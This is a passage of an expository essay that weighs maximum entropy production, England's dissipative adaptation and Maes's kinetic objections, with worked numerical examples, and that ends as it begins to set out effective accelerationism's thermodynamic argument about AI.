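In response to doubts about MEP's status, Dewar (2009) tentatively suggested in *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm* that MEP is MaxEnt applied to nonequilibrium systems rather than a physical principle. He wrote that it "passively translates physical assumptions into macroscopic predictions". On this view, a failed prediction means that the assumptions are wrong, not the method. He suggested that the initials might better stand for "Messenger of Essential Physics". He had made a similar point in 2003, when he wrote that a failed application is informative because it signals a constraint that nobody had taken into account.

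This is a reasonable defence of MaxEnt, and Dewar's later work in ecology shows how it can be useful. *Maximum entropy & maximum entropy production in biological systems* (Dewar, 2015) describes a model of savannas in which trees use more water per unit of area than grass, and grass more than bare ground. The model requires average water use to match the supply, and MaxEnt then gives the most likely mix of trees and grass for each level of supply, without maximising entropy production. If real savannas had a different mix, an ecologist would have reason to look for another influence, such as fire.

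The defence applies to MEP only if MEP is equivalent to MaxEnt. Dewar acknowledged in 2009 that nobody had shown this rigorously for systems arbitrarily far from equilibrium. Until someone does, a failed MEP prediction could mean either that the scientist missed a constraint or that MaxEnt never supported the prediction.

### The cost in testability

Dyke and Kleidon (2010), in *The Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, give the longest defence of MEP as a method of inference. They begin by criticising the view that MEP is a law. Supporters of that view often say that MEP applies to "sufficiently complex" systems without specifying how complex, and then judge whether a system was complex enough by whether the prediction succeeded. Dyke and Kleidon mention experiments on fluids whose viscosity depends on temperature, which seemed to meet the conditions for MEP but had shown no MEP states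 by 2010. They argue that as long as supporters can set aside any such result, MEP read as a law does not meet Karl Popper's standard for a scientific theory, which requires that evidence could in principle refute it.

They recommend using MEP in a cycle instead. A scientist makes a prediction from the known constraints, compares it with observation, and uses any mismatch to improve the list of constraints. They think a scientist learns more from a wrong prediction than from a correct one, which only confirms what the scientist already knew. They accept that the procedure cannot identify which information matters.

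The 12-volt supply with an internal resistance of 2.4 ohms shows how little MEP may contribute to this cycle. If the supply is connected to an unknown device, MEP predicts a current of 2.5 amperes, because the device would produce the most entropy at that current. If the measured current is 1.67 amperes, a follower of Dewar would infer that a constraint is missing and would be right, because the device is a 4.8-ohm resistor. But once the resistance is included as a constraint, Ohm's law fixes the current and there is nothing left to maximise. Any other wrong guess about the current would have prompted the same search for a missing constraint.

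MEP would be better supported if it regularly gave accurate predictions from a few constraints that scientists had chosen in advance. Each prediction could fail, so a particular model is testable even if the method is not. A good record would be evidence that the method is useful for similar systems, but it would not establish that matter generally tends to dissipate energy as fast as possible, because the inference reading does not include that claim.

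The scientist also has to decide where the system ends. Dewar argued in 2003 that his derivation settles this for the climate, because it counts the entropy that heat transport produces and leaves out the much larger amount from absorbing sunlight. But he got this result by treating the radiation as an outside constraint. If the total includes the absorption of sunlight, entropy production is highest when the equator and the poles have the same temperature, which is wrong for the Earth. The general derivation doesn't rule out that choice of system.

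Dewar also suggested that the procedure might extend to economies and biological populations, provided that flows and sources account for every change in the quantities that describe them. The procedure would then maximise a "generalised entropy production", which need not involve heat. So even if the extension worked, it would not imply that economies tend to burn as much fuel as possible.

The inference reading therefore does not support broader versions such as Swenson's law. In his 2015 talk, Dewar listed two common statements about MEP as potentially misleading. One is that MEP follows from the second law and means that the entropy of the universe increases as fast as possible. The other is that a system's entropy production rises towards a maximum over time.

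### Attempts to repair the derivation

The errors in Dewar's proofs do not discredit every use of MaxEnt on paths, an approach physicists call maximum caliber. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) review it alongside MaxEnt, which they describe as a procedure for keeping inferences from data self-consistent. The difficult step is deriving MEP from maximum caliber.

Niven, in *Steady State of a Dissipative Flow-Controlled System* (2009), tried to derive MEP by applying MaxEnt to the instantaneous flows through each tiny region of a system, rather than to paths. *Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* describes the result as "local" and "conditional", so it is not a general principle for whole systems. The same paper argues that MEP must be derivable from MaxEnt because it concerns reproducible behaviour, but this assumes that reproducible behaviour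 obeys MEP, which a derivation would have to show.

A safer approach is to restrict MEP to systems near equilibrium. *The maximum entropy production principle and linear irreversible processes* (2010) shows that MEP is equivalent in this regime to Onsager's principle of least dissipation, which yields linear laws such as Ohm's. A companion paper derives MEP from MaxEnt for systems relaxing towards equilibrium. Grinstein and Linsker's objection does not apply in the linear regime, but the results do not cover the turbulent or living systems that made MEP interesting.

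Dewar and Maritan tried another approach in 2011, using Liouville's theorem, a result in mechanics that a set of possible microscopic states keeps the same volume as it evolves. By 2015 Dewar was presenting MEP as a criterion of stability. Let D be the average entropy a system produces over some period, in units of k. If the entropy produced in each run follows a bell curve, the fluctuation relation requires a variance of 2D, so the typical fluctuation relative to the average is √(2/D). By this measure, a state that produces four times as much entropy is twice as steady.

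This argument again assumes that a bell curve is accurate far from its peak. In the model with 100 ticks, at F = 0.8, the true variance is only about half of 2D. A state with small fluctuations is also not necessarily a likely one, since it may be hard to reach. Dewar's talk listed the basis of MEP among the topics for future work. Martyushev's 2025 argument, which makes MEP true by definition, does not provide that basis.

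## The case for dissipative adaptation

Dewar's stability argument does not explain how a driven system reaches a state. Jeremy England, who developed dissipative adaptation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starts from that question. His theory is about the heat a system releases on its way to an outcome, and it makes no direct claim about how fast the system produces entropy once it arrives. He began with the narrower problem of the least heat a living thing must release to copy itself, and later argued for a general tendency in driven matter.

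### The cost of a copy

The Crooks relation compares a complete record of every molecule's motion with the same record played backwards. Nobody can follow a bacterium in such detail, so England grouped microscopic arrangements into broad conditions, such as "one healthy bacterium in a broth" (I) and "two healthy bacteria" (II). In a preprint, England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he imagined showing every possible arrangement of the atoms to a microbiologist, who would count the live cells in each. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, the published version, averaged the Crooks relation over all the paths from I to II and obtained

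average total entropy produced ≥ k ln [P(I → II) / P(II → I)]

The total is the heat released divided by the temperature, plus any change in the entropy of the broth and its cells. For changes that are hard to undo, England's inequality sets a higher minimum than the second law's zero. If a change is a million times as likely as its reversal, it must produce at least 13.8k of entropy. England assumed random dynamics, but *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives his underlying relation from deterministic dynamics.

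To apply the inequality to self-replication, England supposed that each replicator makes copies at a rate g and that each copy reverts to its raw materials at a rate δ. If making a copy releases heat q and changes the internal entropy by Δs, then

q/kT + Δs/k ≥ ln(g/δ)

A replicator that makes a copy every hour and lasts 1,000 hours must therefore produce at least 6.9k of entropy per copy. Rearranging the formula gives a ceiling on net growth:

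maximum (g − δ) = δ × [exp(q/kT + Δs/k) − 1]

A replicator's maximum growth rate is higher when it releases more heat. For the same heat, the maximum is also higher if the replicator falls apart sooner or if building it takes less internal order.

England illustrated the role of fragility with an RNA molecule that other researchers had evolved in the laboratory to copy itself. It doubles in about an hour by forming a single chemical link, and water takes about four years to break such a link. The logarithm of that ratio is about 10, so each copy has to release at least about 10 kT, and the reaction releases about 17 kT. The same link in DNA lasts some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to about 26 kT, more than the reaction can supply. England took this as support for the idea that RNA came before DNA in the history of life.

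### The *E. coli* estimate

A whole bacterium is harder to treat, because reversing its replication would mean turning a living cell back into food. England argued that this must be less likely than the breaking of every peptide bond that holds the cell's proteins together. *E. coli* has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts about 600 years in water, while the cell divides every 20 minutes.

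The other cell complicates the estimate, since a growing bacterium can't pause for 20 minutes. England judged it more likely that this cell would divide slightly early and that one of its daughters would then disintegrate. He therefore counted two disintegrations and arrived at a minimum of about 42 kT of heat for each peptide bond in the new cell. The measured figure is about 220 kT, less than six times as much. He estimated that arranging the broth's molecules into a cell requires no more than 10 kT per bond, so on this account most of the unavoidable heat comes from making something that does not easily fall apart.

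The number depends heavily on how one models the disintegration. The preprint had put the minimum at 75 kT per bond and the bacterium within a factor of three of that minimum. England also warned that the physical limit may have little to do with what limits *E. coli* in practice. The inequality would allow the bacterium to grow dramatically faster while releasing the same heat, but its growth depends on slow steps such as building proteins accurately. MIT News nevertheless described its replication as "nearly as efficient as possible".

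Reading the result as a law of growth has a more basic problem. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality for conditions I and II but rejects its translation into rates of growth and decay. Suppose a molecule X copies itself from a raw material A, in the reaction X + A → 2X. The exact reverse requires two X molecules to meet, so its rate grows with the square of the population and can't be described by δ, a fixed chance of decay per molecule. X might instead turn back into A on its own. But if that is the main way X disappears, thermodynamics requires that X mainly forms from A without being copied, so it is hardly a replicator.

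Real replicators mostly decay into something other than their raw materials. England knew this but assumed that the true reversal of replication would be slower than the decay that experimenters can measure. Kolchinsky points out that it can be faster. When the by-product of RNA copying is plentiful, the true reverse reaction can remove a link in about a minute, while water takes about four years. Bacteria also die long before all their peptide bonds break. With the observed death rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the formula gives a minimum dissipation of 7.6 kT per division for an *E. coli* cell. The cell actually dissipates more than 40 billion times that much, so the bound is true but too weak to be useful.

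Only the general inequality and the rough estimate of how unlikely a cell is to turn back into broth still hold, and neither implies that matter tends to dissipate more. Even a valid upper limit on growth would not show whether a replicator comes close to it. Brown and Sivak (2019), in *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, move directly from England's growth formula to the conclusion that "systems are more likely to follow trajectories that have higher dissipation", but that conclusion requires a comparison between different outcomes.

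### Two outcomes from one start

Perunov, Marsland and England made this comparison in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, a 2014 preprint that was published in a journal in 2016. In 2015, England gave a simpler version that is easier to derive.

Take a system in some starting arrangement, drive it for a set time, and consider two arrangements it might end up in, A and B. The reverse probability R_A is the chance that the system returns from A to the start in the same time, with all velocities flipped and the drive running backwards. Averaging the Crooks relation over the paths to A gives

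P(A) = R_A / ⟨exp(−Q/kT)⟩_A

Here Q is the heat released, and the angle brackets stand for an average over the paths from the start to A, each weighted by how often it occurs. By conservation of energy, Q equals the work W that the drive does minus any energy the system gains. Substituting this, and dividing by the same equation for B, gives

P(A)/P(B) = exp[−(E_A − E_B)/kT] × (R_A/R_B) × ⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩_B / ⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩_A

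Without a drive, W is zero and the work factor equals 1. If the system also has unlimited time, its final state doesn't depend on where it started, so a return is equally likely from A and from B. Only the energy factor remains, and the formula reduces to the standard equilibrium distribution.

The ratio of reverse probabilities accounts for the kinetic factors. Lowering a barrier between the start and A speeds up transitions in both directions, so it raises both R_A and P(A) without changing the heat released. In a limited time, a system mostly reaches states that are easy to get to, and those are also easy to leave by the same route.

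The work factor is new. If the paths to A reliably absorb a lot of work, ⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩_A is small, which makes A more likely.

Perunov and colleagues wanted a formula for broad outcomes, each of which covers many arrangements. They assumed that the drive lasts long enough for the system to forget its exact starting arrangement, and that the arrangements within each outcome are about equally likely. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

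ln [P(A)/P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B.

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect on an outcome, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| ln Ω | Internal entropy, from the number of arrangements Ω that count as the outcome | Twice as many arrangements make it twice as likely |
| ln R | Logarithm of the reverse probability | An outcome with easier access in both directions is more likely |
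| Ψ | Average heat released on the way there, in units of kT | More heat makes it more likely |
| Φ | Correction for the variation in that heat between paths | More variation makes it less likely |

Energy no longer has a separate term because Ψ already includes the heat a system releases when it falls to a lower energy. A driven system can also raise Ψ by absorbing work and releasing it as heat. If the heat, again measured in units of kT, follows a bell curve, Φ is half its variance.

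### Why the heat has to be reliable

An example with made-up numbers shows the effect of Φ. Suppose A and B have the same internal entropy and the same reverse probability. Every trip to A releases 5 kT of heat. Half the trips to B release 20 kT and the other half release none. The average for B is 10 kT, twice that for A, but A is about 74 times as likely.

This is because half the trips to B release no heat, and by the Crooks relation, their paths are exactly as likely in reverse. Going to B can therefore be only about twice as likely as coming back, while going to A is e⁵, or 148, times as likely as coming back. Since the chance of coming back is the same for both, going to A is much more likely than going to B.

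A driven system can also release heat each time it goes round a cycle and returns to its starting state. Perunov and colleagues show that Φ equals Ψ for such cycles, so the two cancel and the heat does not favour any new arrangement. The 12-volt resistor, for example, can dissipate 60 watts all day without changing into anything else.

This sets the theory apart from MEP. Perunov and colleagues note that a high Ψ resembles earlier maximum principles, but they explicitly reject choosing the outcome with the highest average dissipation. Ψ is also a total over the system's history, whereas MEP is about a rate. A structure could release a lot of heat while it forms and very little afterwards.

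### The step that needs evidence

The two-outcome formula follows from the Crooks relation, but it is hard to use for prediction. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that finding the reverse probabilities requires knowing the rates of all the transitions the system can make. Anyone who knew those rates could simulate the system and would not need the formula. Rare paths that release unusually little heat can also dominate an average of exponentials. They deal with this by averaging only over the paths that account for most of the transitions, and by counting only the reversals of those same paths in R.

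To get from the formula to a tendency, they rely on the enormous number of ways a large collection of particles can be arranged. One could divide these arrangements into outcomes of equal size and pick out those that are equally accessible kinetically from the starting state. The amount of work the system absorbs on the way to these outcomes should still vary widely. The likely outcomes among them are then those with a history of reliably high absorption and dissipation.

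That last sentence follows algebraically if the energies, internal entropies and reverse probabilities are equal. The hypothesis is that such comparisons explain the structures we see in real driven matter. Critics object that real outcomes usually have unequal kinetics, which can outweigh any difference in heat. In *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, Marsh (2022) reports a referee's related warning that a path far more likely than its reverse may still be less likely than a different path from the same start.

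Physicists are still developing the idea. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) restates the hypothesis with much the same factors, and claims only that the work term can dominate in a driven system. In a quantum model inspired by light-harvesting molecules in living things, however, the best self-organisation does not always require the most work, according to *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025).

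### Three states in a row

The clearest demonstration of the mechanism is a model that Perunov and colleagues solved by hand. A particle sits in the middle of three states in a row, with a barrier on each side. All three states have zero energy, and random thermal kicks occasionally carry the particle over a barrier. Each extra kT of barrier height makes a hop e times rarer. If both barriers are 10 kT high and there is no drive, the particle is equally likely to hop left or right.

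Now the drive raises and lowers the left-hand state and barrier together by 5 kT, many times before the particle is likely to hop, while the right-hand side stays the same.

| Moment in the cycle | Left barrier | Left state | Climb from middle to left | Climb back from left to middle | Heat released by a hop left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest point | 5 kT | −5 kT | 5 kT | 10 kT | 5 kT |
| Midpoint | 10 kT | 0 | 10 kT | 10 kT | 0 |
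| Highest point | 15 kT | 5 kT | 15 kT | 10 kT | −5 kT |

At the lowest point, the particle has to climb only 5 kT to go left but 10 kT to go right, so left is favoured by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A hop to the left at that moment releases 5 kT of heat, because the particle lands in a state 5 kT lower, while a hop to the right releases none. The difference in heat, in units of kT, is therefore exactly the logarithm of the advantage, which matches the formula.

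Over a whole cycle the advantage is smaller, a factor of about 27, which can be used to check the fluctuation term, Φ. The average hop to the left releases about 4.5 kT, so if only the average mattered, the advantage would be e⁴·⁵, or roughly 90. But some hops happen at less favourable moments and release less heat, or even absorb it. Φ is about 1.2, and subtracting it from 4.5 leaves 3.3, which gives an advantage of e³·³, or about 27.

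Perunov and colleagues call their arrangement a contrivance. They made the state and the barrier move together so that the climb back would always be 10 kT, the same as on the right. This keeps the return probabilities equal, so only the heat can differ. If the drive moved the barrier alone, hops to the left would be just as common but would release no heat, and the whole advantage would appear in the reverse probability instead.

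They also built a case in which fluctuations are decisive. A particle can move between two states over either of two barriers, which move in opposite phase while one of the states moves as well. Hops over one barrier typically release heat and hops over the other typically absorb an equal amount, so the average heat is zero. When the energies involved are larger, the average stays at zero and the return stays about as easy, but the fluctuations grow and the particle reaches the new state more slowly. The drive can push the particle forward over one barrier and help it back over the other.

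### How the way back closes

England based the general case on a simple physical interpretation of the three-state model. Energy from the drive helps a system over a barrier that it would rarely cross through thermal fluctuations alone. If the system then releases that energy as heat, the energy spreads through the surroundings and is no longer available to carry the system back, so the change of shape is likely to last. A change that dissipates little energy is easier to undo.

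Each change may be close to random, but the ones that are hard to reverse accumulate. After a long time, the system's shape should reflect the times when it happened to absorb and dissipate a lot of work. To an observer, the system may look as if something had fitted it to its drive.

The fit can be quite specific because absorption depends on shape. Someone pushing a child on a swing does the most work by pushing in time with the swing's natural rhythm. A cluster of particles also has natural frequencies, which depend on how the particles are arranged. Under a drive of one frequency, some arrangements absorb much more work than others, and England expected the system to be more likely to have passed through those arrangements.

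This argument doesn't require anything to reproduce. Perunov and colleagues suggest that there may be many well-adapted structures that had no parents, and name sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes as candidates. For systems that do replicate, they say that the Darwinian and thermodynamic accounts "become one and the same". Given Kolchinsky's objection, that claim goes too far if it rests on the 2013 bound. A replicator can also outgrow its rivals by using a faster chemical route, without releasing more heat per copy.

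In the theory, a structure that absorbs work well must use some of that work to change shape, or the dissipation will not be reliable and irreversible. But changing shape could spoil its ability to absorb work. Replication avoids this problem because it changes the system as a whole while preserving the pattern that absorbs work well. Perunov and colleagues think this may be why the most striking cases of adaptation are living things.

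Their argument that inanimate matter should behave similarly is looser. They picture a large collection of atoms as a single particle hopping through a space with about 10²⁵ directions, and think it reasonable to suppose that a few of those directions work like the left-hand side of the three-state model. They may well be right, but how much of the system's movement would follow those directions rather than the others depends on the particular system.

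### Papers and press

In 2015, England called the notion of a vast set of equally accessible outcomes a "speculative hypothesis that must be tested empirically in particular systems". He mentioned a few encouraging laboratory results, and later simulations and experiments have tested the idea more directly.

England also denied that dissipation must keep rising. A wine glass that resonates with a loud note absorbs energy from it very well until it breaks. The fragments have a history of exceptional absorption but can no longer absorb much energy. The most likely outcome of driving a system is sometimes, in his words, "a pile of broken shards".

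Near equilibrium, dissipation falls. England argued that in this case his principle requires only that a system produce extra entropy while it settles. He also argued that Prigogine's minimum holds once the system has settled. The two resistors in series fit this description.

England's public statements were bolder. In January 2014, Quanta Magazine's *A New Physics Theory of Life* quoted him as saying that the origin and evolution of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". He also said that if you shine light on a random clump of atoms for long enough, "it should not be so surprising that you get a plant". According to the article, his formula indicates that driven matter will often restructure itself to dissipate more and more energy. England himself spoke of clumps of atoms that resonate "better and better" with their surroundings.

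The article drew on the paper about the heat cost of self-replication, which contains no such result. The preprint with the two-outcome formula came out eleven months later, and it does not support the comparison with rocks either. A rock rolls down almost any slope, so one can predict its direction without studying the particular hill, but whether driven matter comes to absorb more work depends on its barriers, its drive and the outcomes within reach. To tell whether the formula favours a plant over some other arrangement of the clump of atoms, one would have to account for how hard each is to reach, and nobody knows how to calculate that for a plant.

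According to Quanta Magazine, England's colleagues generally accepted his mathematics at the time, but his claim to have found the driving force behind life remained unproven. The Harvard chemist Eugene Shakhnovich called the ideas interesting but "extremely speculative", especially when applied to living things. Mara Prentiss, a Harvard physicist, was more enthusiastic and proposed comparing mutant cells to see whether those that dissipate more energy also replicate faster. Such a correlation would be weak evidence, though, because cells that grow faster for any reason also tend to burn more food.

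## The case that dissipation alone does not decide outcomes

How hard an outcome is to reach depends on kinetic factors. The physicists Christian Maes of KU Leuven and Marco Baiesi of the University of Padova argue that far from equilibrium these factors matter as much as dissipation. If they are right, no principle based on entropy production alone can be general. Maes considers it incomplete to say that driven systems organise themselves to return to equilibrium, which he calls almost a "folk" idea, because the energy and entropy that determine what happens at equilibrium are not enough to do so under a continuing drive. Some people add that systems return "as fast as possible", and that intuition sometimes motivates MEP.

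### The two parts of a rate

Consider a system that hops between states, such as a molecule that changes shape. Each hop produces an amount of entropy s in the surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. With a single heat bath, s is the heat released divided by kT. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, split the rate of every hop into two parts:

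rate of the hop = ψ × exp(s/2)

rate of the reverse hop = ψ × exp(−s/2)

The dissipative part, exp(s/2), speeds up the hop and slows down its reverse. The symmetric part, ψ (psi), is the same in both directions. It measures how open the channel between the two states is, so lowering the barrier between them raises ψ. Dividing the forward rate by the reverse rate cancels ψ and leaves exp(s), which is the Crooks relation for a single hop. The split assumes that each heat bath or chemical supply itself stays in equilibrium and interacts only weakly with the system.

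A drive can change ψ as well as s. Baiesi and Maes describe a particle pushed along a line by a force, where ψ falls as the force grows. This can happen when obstacles are in the way. In their formula, raising the force from 1 kT to 5 kT per step makes the particle dissipate 57% more power but advance at less than a third of its former speed.

### Rival outcomes

Suppose a system can move from its starting state to either A or B. Moving to A produces much more entropy, but the channel to A is a thousand times narrower.

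| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy produced, s | 10 | 2 |
| ψ, per second | 0.001 | 1 |
| Rate of going there, per second | 0.148 | 2.72 |
| Rate of coming back, per second | 0.0000067 | 0.368 |
| Going there ÷ coming back | 22,000 | 7.4 |

Over many fresh starts, the system goes to B about 18 times as often as to A, although A dissipates five times as much. In the hopping model of Perunov and colleagues, a barrier just 3 kT higher on the way to A would be enough to cause this.

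Both hops obey the Crooks relation, which links the rate of each path to the rate of its reverse. Going to A is 22,000 times as fast as coming back from A, and going to B is 7.4 times as fast as coming back from B. These ratios don't determine whether the hop to A is faster than the hop to B, because ψ, which differs between the two hops, cancels out of both.

Sawada and Toma overlook this in *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution Toward Multi-Body Life*. They start from a formula, which they credit to England's 2013 paper, in which a system is roughly exp(σt) times as likely to produce entropy at a rate σ over a time t as to consume it at the same rate. Because this ratio grows with σ, they conclude that the formula is "equivalent to MEPP [the MEP principle] when there are several choice of events". Effective accelerationists also appeal to the Crooks relation.

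The conclusion does not follow. Suppose the entropy that a system produces in one run follows a bell curve with an average of 2. The formula then requires a variance of 4. Producing 10 is 22,000 times as likely as consuming 10, as the formula requires, but about 3,000 times less likely than producing 2.

The slip affects Sawada and Toma's larger claims. They describe the huge entropy production of modern technology as "the goal of nature" and tools as only the medium. Their model of the human brain does not test this, because it assumes that entropy production is proportional to group size. Its other two equations make brain size and group size increase each other.

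England's two-outcome formula, by contrast, compares A with B, and it gives the right answer when the reverse probabilities are included. The extra heat favours A by a factor of e⁸, or about 2,981. But over a short time, a return from A is about 54,600 times less likely than a return from B, so A is only about 1/18 as likely as B (2,981/54,600). The formula cannot predict the outcome without the reverse probabilities, which depend on ψ.

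### Landauer's blowtorch

B's advantage in this example may be temporary. Suppose that A and B connect only to the starting state and that there is no drive, so the heats come from fixed differences in energy. The system soon returns from B to the starting state, but it rarely leaves A. After ten minutes, it would be in A more than 99.9% of the time. Kinetic factors affect only how long this takes, and one might hope that driven systems, given enough time, also end up in the state whose formation releases more heat.

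In 1975 Rolf Landauer argued that principles based on entropy production cannot be generally valid. He considered a particle that moves between two valleys over a hill, with one slope hotter than the other, as if heated by a blowtorch. The extra heat helps the particle climb that slope, so it spends more of its time in the valley on the other side, even though neither valley's depth has changed. How the particle divides its time therefore depends on conditions along the route between the valleys, where it spends very little time.

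*Heat bounds and the blowtorch theorem* (Maes and Netočný, 2012) proves a version of this for systems at a single temperature. If every route from one state to another releases heat, the system spends more time in the second state, whatever the kinetics. But if one route releases heat and another absorbs it, changing ψ alone can determine which state the system spends more time in.

Three states in a ring illustrate the theorem. A drive pushes the system clockwise so that every clockwise hop releases 2 kT, and ψ starts at 1 per second for each channel. One channel is then narrowed a hundredfold.

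| Narrow channel | Time in state 1 | Time in state 2 | Time in state 3 | Entropy production, in k per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.7 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 85% | 3% | 12% | 0.14 |
| Between 3 and 1 | 3% | 12% | 85% | 0.14 |

The system spends more time in the state just before the narrow channel. In the last two rows, each hop releases the same heat and the ring produces entropy at the same rate. But state 1 is 34 times as occupied as state 2 in one row and a fifth as occupied in the other, so no rule that depends on dissipation alone could predict both results.

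Without the drive, the hops would release no heat and the system would spend a third of its time in each state, however narrow the channels were. Maes finds it surprising that heat alone is enough to determine where a system spends its time at or near equilibrium, since it seems obvious that the kinetics should matter too.

Heat still limits the ratio of occupations in the driven ring. The clockwise route from state 2 to state 1 releases 4 kT, and the direct route absorbs 2 kT. By a bound that Maes and Netočný derive, the occupation of state 1 must be between e⁻² and e⁴ (about 0.14 and 55) times that of state 2. Kinetic factors determine where the ratio falls in that range.

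If a defender of MEP counts the width of each channel as a constraint, nothing is left to maximise, just as when the resistance of the device on the 12-volt supply is known. *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production* (2025) compares the steady states of such networks with other possible distributions over the same states. The steady state generally does not minimise entropy production, and it never maximises it. This leaves open the narrower claim that a system with several steady states tends to settle in the one that produces the most entropy.

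Chemists have found the same dependence on kinetics in molecules that use a chemical fuel to assemble. *Chemically Fueled Self‐Assembly in Biology and Chemistry* describes simulations in which fuel activates molecules so they can pair up. When the reactions with fuel and waste are kinetically symmetric, equal numbers of molecules go around the cycle in each direction. The most stable structure is then the most common, as it would be at equilibrium, despite a constant supply of fuel.

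### Motors, clocks and sensors

Even if all this is true, living things might still work better when they dissipate more. Baiesi and Maes tested this idea on three models from biology.

Kinesin is a protein that hauls cargo along tracks inside cells, using the molecule ATP as fuel. Baiesi and Maes modeled the motor with rates that other researchers had fitted to experiments, and gave it about four-fifths of the load that would stall it. They then raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar (mM), the typical range in cells, which increased the dissipation. The motor's efficiency, the share of the fuel's power that goes into pulling the load, rose, peaked near 3.5 mM and then fell. Baiesi and Maes suggest that natural selection may have tuned kinesin to these conditions, but a cell might sometimes do better with a faster, more wasteful motor.

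The second model is the Brusselator, a chemical clock that stands in for circadian clocks, which keep organisms on a 24-hour cycle. It isolates the kinetic factor best, because Baiesi and Maes multiplied the rates of one reaction and its reverse by the same factor, ψ, which does not change the entropy produced each time a reaction occurs. As ψ rose from 0.6 to 1.2, total dissipation fell, but the clock kept the most regular time near 0.84, at an intermediate level of dissipation. At 0.68, it dissipated more than at 0.84, and its periods varied more.

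In sensory adaptation, a cell's response to a new stimulus returns to its usual level, so the cell can detect the next change. In the model Baiesi and Maes studied, a feedback signal restores this level with some error. When they varied the noise in the feedback, the error was smallest at an intermediate level of dissipation. When they varied the speed of the feedback, they again found no general link between error and dissipation. This contradicts a 2012 statement by P. R. ten Wolde that faster or more accurate adaptation "inevitably requires more energy dissipation per unit of time".

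These are counterexamples to a universal rule, and Baiesi and Maes do not claim that dissipation and performance are unrelated. Below 3.5 mM, kinesin's efficiency and dissipation rise together. But Baiesi and Maes also cite cases in which kinetic factors do more than adjust performance. In a model of myosin V, another motor protein, changing only how often the motor hops back and forth between two of its states can reverse its direction.

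### Frenesy

Maes (2026), in *Entropy and Frenesy*, proposes that dissipation makes new structures possible and frenesy selects among them. Frenesy, his word for how active a system is regardless of direction, depends on how many hops the system makes and how long it waits between them. He compares this to a flute, in which a stream of air supplies the energy for a sound but the pipe and its open holes determine the note. Similarly, driving a magnet can produce combinations of magnetic phases that are impossible at equilibrium, but whether they appear may depend on the kinetics.

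Maes's claim that entropy production alone does not decide outcomes is a theorem for systems that hop between a finite number of states. His claim that frenesy helps decide them is much less certain. He accepts that some of his mechanical examples, such as a spinning top that turns itself upside down, can be fully explained without frenesy. He also says it is unclear how to define activity measurably for a large collection of interacting particles. Most of the systems that interest England are of that kind, so physicists cannot yet use frenesy to predict what they will do either.

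Maes quotes a remark about the origin of life by Charles Bennett that Landauer had passed on. Bennett said that to find out whether life is the preferred state of a planet, one has to consider the transitions between the living and lifeless states, as well as compare the states themselves.

### England's answer

Perunov, England and colleagues had addressed the kinetic objection before Baiesi and Maes published their paper. They accepted that kinetic factors matter, so they compared only equally accessible outcomes and expected reliable dissipation to determine which of those would occur.

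They also thought dissipation might sometimes be high and reliable enough to outweigh poor access, and it can be. For example, if a hop to A produced 16 units of entropy instead of 10, A would be slightly more likely than B despite its narrow channel.

The reply is weak because the outcome that occurs need not belong to the equally accessible group. If a million arrangements are equally accessible, the one that dissipates most reliably may well be the most likely of them. But a more accessible arrangement outside the group can still be more likely, just as B is more likely than A. The argument would work for real matter if accessibility varied much less than dissipation, or if the two tended to go together. Neither follows from the Crooks relation, and barrier heights affect rates exponentially, as heat does.

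Even when all states are equally accessible, heat may not decide the outcome. Maes and Netočný analyse networks without barriers, where all states are "equally accessible from everywhere". At low temperatures, the total time a system spends in each state of such a network depends only on the state's lifetime, or how long each visit lasts.

In the ring, too, the heat released on arriving in a state does not alone determine how much time the system spends there. If ψ is again 1 per second for all three channels, but the clockwise hops out of states 1, 2 and 3 release 2, 10 and 10 kT, the system spends 96% of its time in state 1, because the hop out of it releases the least heat and is therefore the slowest. Clockwise hops into states 1 and 3 each release 10 kT, but the system spends 55 times as long in state 1 as in state 3.

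This ring even meets England's condition that the reverse probabilities be equal, because after a long time the system is equally likely to be in the original starting state whichever state it set out from. State 1 is the likelier outcome, yet a system that ends there has released about 11 kT less heat, on average, than one that ends in state 3, because it has typically been resting in state 1 for a while. Someone who expected the likelier outcome to have the more dissipative history would therefore pick the wrong state. The two-outcome formula still holds, since Φ, the correction for fluctuations in the heat, is about 15 lower for state 1.

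Some chemists think that persistence also matters more than dissipation in biology. *How and why kinetics, thermodynamics, and chemistry induce the logic* proposes that systems evolve towards states that persist. For things that reproduce, such a state is a population that lasts because it keeps replacing its members.

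## The thermodynamic argument about the future of AI

England developed dissipative adaptation to explain how order arises in driven matter, including living things. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who writes as Beff Jezos, extends the idea to civilisation and AI. He announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022. Its supporters came to include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup investor Y Combinator, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Verdon also runs Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware based on thermodynamics.

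### Five steps from matter to AI

Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, sets out his reasons as a list of short points. Put in order, the physical argument runs as follows:

1. Matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, in ways that help it to last and to replicate.
2. By the fluctuation relations, futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy are exponentially more probable.
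3. Evolution, intelligence and markets are special cases of this process.
4. Thermodynamics therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations, whatever they are made of.
5. People should therefore help to speed the process up.

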